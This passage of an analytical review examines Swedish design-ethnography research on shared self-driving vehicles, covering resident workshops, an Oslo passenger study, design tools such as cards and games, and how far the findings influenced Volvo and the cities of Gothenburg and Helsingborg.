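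Another participant, Kerstin, said that when she imagined the risks, she thought about being stuck in a small pod with someone who tried to touch her or smelled of alcohol, not about the driving. Many parents would let their children ride with strangers from the local area but were suspicious of people from elsewhere. They and others suggested identifying passengers as they got in and installing cameras, an emergency stop and a screen for talking to a human operator. Kerstin also proposed a pod that would pick up only children going to an activity such as floorball or scouts.

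In many workshops, participants became more willing to overlook some of their worries when they imagined what a pod could do for them. Parents could work longer instead of leaving early to drive their children, and elderly neighbours could get out more. The teenagers imagined doing homework, eating breakfast or having a party on the way. Any good local transport service, with or without a driver, would provide many of these benefits.

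Raats and colleagues conclude that trust depends at least as much on human relationships as on the technology. This convincingly explains what decides whether people would get into a pod. But trusting a stranger not to harass you is different from trusting a vehicle not to crash, and knowing the other passengers does not make a crash less likely.

The workshops also encouraged people to talk about relationships. The researchers brought together people who knew each other, asked them to plan a shared service, and gave them a vehicle they could not see in operation. It isn't surprising that they said little about how well it drove. Raats and colleagues acknowledge that confident speakers may dominate such discussions and that their findings are specific to the setting.

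### Passengers in Oslo

A more recent study in Norway helps to separate what people imagine about automated vehicles from what they notice once they have ridden in one. In *Small talk in a small vehicle*, Aasvik, Berge and Hagenzieker (2026) interviewed 12 people aged 22 to 75 who had used an on-demand service in Groruddalen, a suburban district of Oslo. Ruter, the public transport authority, ran the service in ordinary traffic at up to 60 km/h, and passengers booked rides between 69 stops by app. The cars operated at Level 2, with a legally responsible safety driver at the controls.

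The interviews support the Halmstad group's emphasis on everyday life. Passengers liked the service for trips that were otherwise difficult, such as a steep walk or an awkward journey across the valley, but saw less point in it where buses and trains already worked well. One woman who relied on public transport took the car when it was waiting at a nearby stop, much as she would have taken a bus. Several people also trusted the service because Ruter ran it, and said they would worry more about data protection and accountability if the operator were Tesla or a Chinese company.

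But the Oslo passengers also talked a lot about the driving. They were impressed when the car handled roundabouts smoothly and noticed pedestrians, and they had more doubts when the safety driver repeatedly took over in winter conditions. If the safety driver explained why the car had braked or why they had intervened, passengers tended to accept a small fault as part of testing. Without an explanation, they took the same fault as a sign that the technology wasn't good enough. The Oslo passengers' interest in the driving suggests that the Gothenburg neighbours said so little about performance partly because their pod was imaginary.

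The Oslo findings on strangers are less conclusive. Several passengers thought that young women might feel exposed in the back seat, but the young women in the study didn't describe themselves that way. However, only one of the 12 had shared a ride with a stranger, and a safety driver always sat in the front. The Gothenburg teenagers worried about having no driver to turn to. Aasvik and colleagues also note that many of their participants were unusually interested in technology, so more sceptical passengers might have reacted differently even with a driver on board.

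## How the findings reached car designers and city planners

### A workshop that failed

The Halmstad researchers first tried to pass on their findings at a workshop during HEAD. They presented long, detailed accounts of people's driving routines and what they expected from self-driving cars, but Volvo's designers needed firm requirements they could build to.

Fors and colleagues report that, in later interviews, one interaction designer called the workshop a "shock". He found it too academic and too far from his daily work, and said that research papers put him to sleep within five minutes. In big formal meetings he preferred to keep quiet or repeat the company's line, so that he couldn't be wrong. He wanted small, informal "kitchen table meetings" instead. Another developer thought the findings were valuable but felt that someone had to translate them into a carmaker's working culture.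 He also wondered whether ethnography's open-ended, improvised character might itself be useful.

The two men were describing different problems. A better format can help a designer who is bored or afraid to speak, but it doesn't supply the details a specification needs. If an ethnographer reports that a driver used the distance control to let another car merge, an engineer still has to decide how fast the gap should open and at what speeds, and a product manager wants to know how many buyers would use it. Researchers can't get those numbers from riding with a few families. Over the following years, the group worked mostly on the format.

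### Cards, maps and films

The researchers began making things that people could pass around and argue about. The AD Futures cards are a deck with headings such as trust, tricks, routines, skills and expectations. Each card illustrates a finding from the fieldwork and explains what it might mean for design. A workshop leader can use the whole deck or choose the cards that suit the task, and participants use them to question their assumptions. A separate set of concept cards gives the group's definitions of ideas such as trust and sharing.

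Halmstad University's *From ethnography to analysis and insights* explains that the researchers choose real examples in which a general pattern shows up clearly, so that designers can imagine being in the same situation. The group rejects personas, the invented characters that designers often use to represent a type of user. The researchers also showed video clips of people's routines, partly because viewers remember the clips.

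The first AHA workshop, in October 2018, brought Volvo's car designers together with planners from Gothenburg and Helsingborg. Halmstad University's *Insights workshop* describes how participants watched clips of two people's commutes, then worked in mixed groups with commute journey maps, each of which set out one person's trip to work as a series of daily routines. The groups marked points on the maps where a new service might help. They also filled in tables that put each organisation's view side by side, along with the commercial value, social value and feasibility of the ideas. Each group then had to invent a service that needed all the organisations and dealt with a real situation from the fieldwork. One group proposed self-driving cars that suburban residents could order by app to take them to the bus stop. The exercise was meant to teach the partners to work together, not to produce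 a finished service.

HEAD also produced *Sparks*, a series of short speculative films meant to provoke ideas and feelings before a discussion about design or strategy. On 20 June 2018 the project presented its results to Volvo employees and invited guests at an exhibition in Volvohallen. The researchers turned the insight cards into an interactive exhibit for Volvo's in-house conferences.

The tool closest to company decisions was the "impact map", a strategic plan built around users' needs and intended for the project and future products. Rydström and colleagues based it on the ethnography, a study with users and other interested parties in Stockholm, and focus groups with Volvo owners and other people in Los Angeles, London and Shanghai. Even if Volvo's planners followed the map closely, it would be hard to tell whether they were acting on the home visits or the focus groups.

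### Redesigning a family's commute

At a later AHA workshop, participants used fieldwork to develop design ideas. According to Halmstad University's *Implications workshop*, their task was to find out how a family could use its private car less each day. They worked from three planning principles chosen from an earlier workshop: social inclusiveness, better health and well-being, and shared mobility.

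The researchers condensed their fieldwork into a comic strip about a single mother with three children. On her way to work she drops the children at school and nursery, and on the way home she fits in hockey practice and the grocery shopping. Every group had the strip in front of it all day, along with a board listing problems from the fieldwork.

The participants split up among four stations. At one, they planned a fictional city called Flexborg on a map that showed only a few fixed places, such as the hospital, the airport and the school. At two others, they designed a city car and a rural car, using pushchairs, sports equipment and shopping bags as props. At the fourth, they designed a service to connect all the ways of travelling. When one group's idea depended on another's, a messenger carried over a "requirement card", which could help the other group or upset its plans.

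Most of the resulting service ideas made the family's logistics easier. They included a laundry service that would collect children's sports clothes from the sports centre and wash them, food deliveries to a place the customer chose, and a rural car service for teenagers. The groups also repeatedly raised privacy and the safe transport of children.

The exercise drew car designers' attention to hockey bags and nursery times, which they might otherwise have overlooked. But a laundry service would help this mother whether or not her car could drive itself. The planners, rather than the mother, also set the goal of using the car less. Because the comic strip combined findings into one journey, its heroine resembled the kind of persona the group rejects. Fors and colleagues say they decided not to involve residents directly in this first project and treated the partner organisations as its users.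 A parent with three children could have told them whether changing vehicles at a hub would make the day easier or harder.

### Personal pods become a warning

Residents were more involved in AHA II. In one stage of the fieldwork, 20 people aged 14 to 77 from Bergum-Gunnilse took part in interviews and drive-alongs. Participants drove their own cars around the area while two researchers followed in a Volvo and talked to them by phone.

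Transport planners speak of a "last mile challenge", meaning that people choose the car because it is hard to get between home and public transport. Many hope that shared self-driving vehicles will fill the gap. Fors, Brodersen and colleagues, in *Investigating ADM in Shared Mobility*, argue that this description is too simple. Amanda, a mother of four, had faster options but walked the last 25 minutes to work because she liked the exercise and the time with her music. Pernilla drove her children to school after they lost their publicly funded taxi. She thought they would rather cycle, but the road was dangerous and had no cycle path, so building one could help her, as could a self-driving pod.

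The researchers collected such stories in a catalogue and used drafts of it in workshops with designers, planners and public transport staff. At the start, the partners' goals included personal self-driving pods that would take people wherever they wanted on demand. After discussing the fieldwork, they wrote best-case and worst-case scenarios in groups, and the pods ended up among the worst cases.

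Halmstad University's *Methodology Catalogue* calls this scenario "Lonely and Excluding Pod life". Every adult and child has a pod with limited mileage. Wealthy families buy extra pods to travel further, and oversized shuttles become a status symbol. People travelling together link their pods but still sit alone.

The project then developed a longer scenario, "Future Pod Life", set after fleets of personal pods have failed. In it, cities have banned privately owned fossil-fuel vehicles, and neighbours organise shared vehicles. Some commuters may travel into the city only every other day. Rural areas still need self-driving pods.

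Two service concepts belong to this imagined world:

- **Community value-based travelling** is a pool of shuttles that serves existing groups, such as neighbours, families and football teams, and gives older people a way to get around. An AI system predicts when and where passengers should meet, taking into account energy use, carbon emissions and the other transport available.
- **The pop-up or virtual mobility hub** replaces a fixed interchange with one that can move. A shuttle might double as a waiting shelter, or a hub might appear at a sports ground during training. In the virtual version, a service reads people's calendars and tracks their movements to suggest where a team should meet for work.

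The concepts address the complaint that planners care only about speed and cost. But the virtual hub would require people to share a lot of private information, and privacy was a recurring worry in the workshops.

The professionals were also more critical of pods than the residents had been. The researchers drew four models of local transport from the residents' workshops: an on-demand self-driving pod, a regular minibus, a system for sharing lifts to clubs and activities, and a pool of large vehicles for occasional use. One resident invented a story about Sandra, a 57-year-old wheelchair user in the countryside, whose pod picks her up wherever she needs it, takes her to hospital in an emergency and keeps her from being isolated. The partners' scenarios are good evidence that they reconsidered their aims, but they don't show that pods would make people lonely.

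### Friction on purpose

AHA II also produced two games for use in other projects. The Common Ground Game is based on 21 scenarios that residents wrote, which the researchers sorted into the themes of resilience, opportunity and community. Players start with an idea for a transport service and work through the themes in order or by rolling a die. They might have to say how the service would benefit the local community, or how people could use it regardless of their means. At the end, they list what to investigate next and who will do it.

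The Friction Cards introduce complications. On one card, the service has banned players for something their children did, and on another, they can use it only five times a month. Halmstad University's *Friction cards* (2022) gives further examples, such as passengers who can't use a smartphone or who live on an unpaved road. Designers can address such problems much more easily before a service exists than after it has stranded someone.

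Fors and colleagues take the idea of friction from the anthropologist Anna Tsing and use it to describe the tensions that arise when people with different knowledge and priorities have to work together. They argue that these tensions are productive because they make people slow down and question their assumptions. The ethnographer's job, which they call "patching", is to prepare materials that bring disagreements into the open and then to help people find enough common ground to continue.

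Some of the friction was unplanned. In the first AHA project, city staff felt outnumbered and struggled to be heard, and the academic way of working made this worse. A planner who feels ignored may stop contributing. The theory also makes failure hard to recognise, because researchers can count agreement as success and conflict as productive friction. To show that a conflict was productive, they need to point to something people later did differently.

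### What changed at Volvo

In December 2018, Rydström and colleagues wrote that HEAD's findings had "a direct impact" on how Volvo would implement self-driving functions. Volvo employees were among the co-authors, and the claim appears in a section on how the project met its funder's targets. Rydström and colleagues do not name any function that Volvo added, changed or dropped because of the research.

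The finding most likely to have ended up in a car comes from a test-track study that compared two kinds of steering-wheel paddle, the gear shifter and a menu as ways for a driver to start handing over control. But the report doesn't specify which worked best or whether Volvo used any of them, and the study was an experiment rather than ethnography.

By January 2026, Fors and colleagues were reporting that Volvo had reorganised and reduced its human-centred design work on future mobility services, including self-driving vehicles, and had turned to interaction design inside the car and to developing electric vehicles. The 2018 claim could still be true, since Volvo may have used some findings before it changed course, but the company evidently didn't consider this kind of work essential. Fors and colleagues don't name any product feature that came from the research. Carmakers rarely publish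 the reasons for their design decisions, though, so the research could have influenced Volvo's products without any public record of it.

Volvo's cutback is weak evidence of the research's quality, because much of the industry was retreating too. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture Argo AI in 2022, and in 2024 General Motors shut down its Cruise robotaxis and Apple gave up its car project. Volvo also had technical trouble. In 2017 it aimed to have a fully self-driving car on the road by 2021, but it fell far short, according to Dagens PS's *Volvo tar hjälp av Nvidia* (2026). In 2022 Volvo Cars announced Ride Pilot, an unsupervised driving function for its new electric SUV, the EX90, but Auto Express reported that early versions came without hands-free Level 3 driving.

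Volvo has since returned to the goal. In October 2026 it expanded its partnership with the chipmaker Nvidia to develop cars that can drive themselves from door to door, including on motorways, on busy city streets and while parking. According to Evertiq's *Volvo Cars expands Nvidia partnership for automated driving* (2026), the company wants to introduce "eyes-off and mind-off driving" gradually. Dagens PS reports that its immediate aim is a more modest driver-assistance system, which Volvo expects to introduce before the end of the decade.

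Volvo will also switch to Nvidia's driving model. If the Halmstad studies influenced how Volvo's earlier software behaved in traffic, that influence may be lost in the switch. But Volvo will still build the complete system, and its designers will have to help drivers understand a car that does nearly everything but leaves them responsible for it. The Drive Me families were in a similar position with a less capable car, so Volvo could make more use of what they learned about driver assistance than of what anyone imagined about pods.

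### What changed in the cities

Fors and colleagues report a more lasting effect in Gothenburg and Helsingborg. Both cities used to hold fairly distant "citizen dialogues". They now involve residents more directly in developing ideas and increasingly set up test beds and living labs, where residents and organisations try out new services in a real neighbourhood.

City representatives also helped write planning guidelines during AHA II. They identified four problems, including a lack of methods for taking social values into account and too much emphasis on saving time and money. They drafted guidelines for each problem and revised them with people from industry, public transport and universities. Under one guideline, "People are not numbers", planners should talk with residents and find measures of social life to use alongside efficiency. The guideline doesn't specify these measures, so planners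 would still need to develop them.

Much of the evidence that the partners learned from the projects comes from group interviews that the researchers held afterwards. A mobility expert from Helsingborg, who in 20 years in the field had never before shaken hands with someone from industry, had realised that people hold many values besides efficiency and accessibility. A Volvo participant said the company needed to learn new methods to understand people's real needs. These accounts of what individuals learned are believable, but the interviewees had worked with the researchers for years, and people in that position tend to be generous. Swedish funders were also promoting public engagement at the time, so the two cities might have moved in this direction anyway. Comparing them with similar cities outside the project would help to settle that.

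Fors and colleagues would object to judging their work by product features. They argue that design ethnography is valuable because it changes how organisations think and work with others, which they call "deep scaling". The argument is reasonable for a city, which may use a better way of consulting residents in hundreds of later decisions. It is less convincing for Volvo, where the collaboration began, because the company later reduced this kind of work. Even if individual designers there learned something lasting, they had less opportunity to use it.

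A participant from Helsingborg praised the project for providing an analysis of residents' views that the city couldn't do itself because it employed no ethnographers. Unless the city hires some or trains its staff, it will be less able to do this analysis once the researchers leave.

Drive Sweden reports that the team planned to use its tools in two European Union research projects, SPINE on public transport and GreenLog on deliveries. That shows that other researchers and funders saw promise in the tools. Neither Drive Sweden's final report nor the 2026 account by Fors and colleagues describes a bus route, cycle path or car-sharing scheme that planners designed differently because of what people in Drottninghög or Bergum-Gunnilse had told them. Such a change would be better evidence of practical influence.
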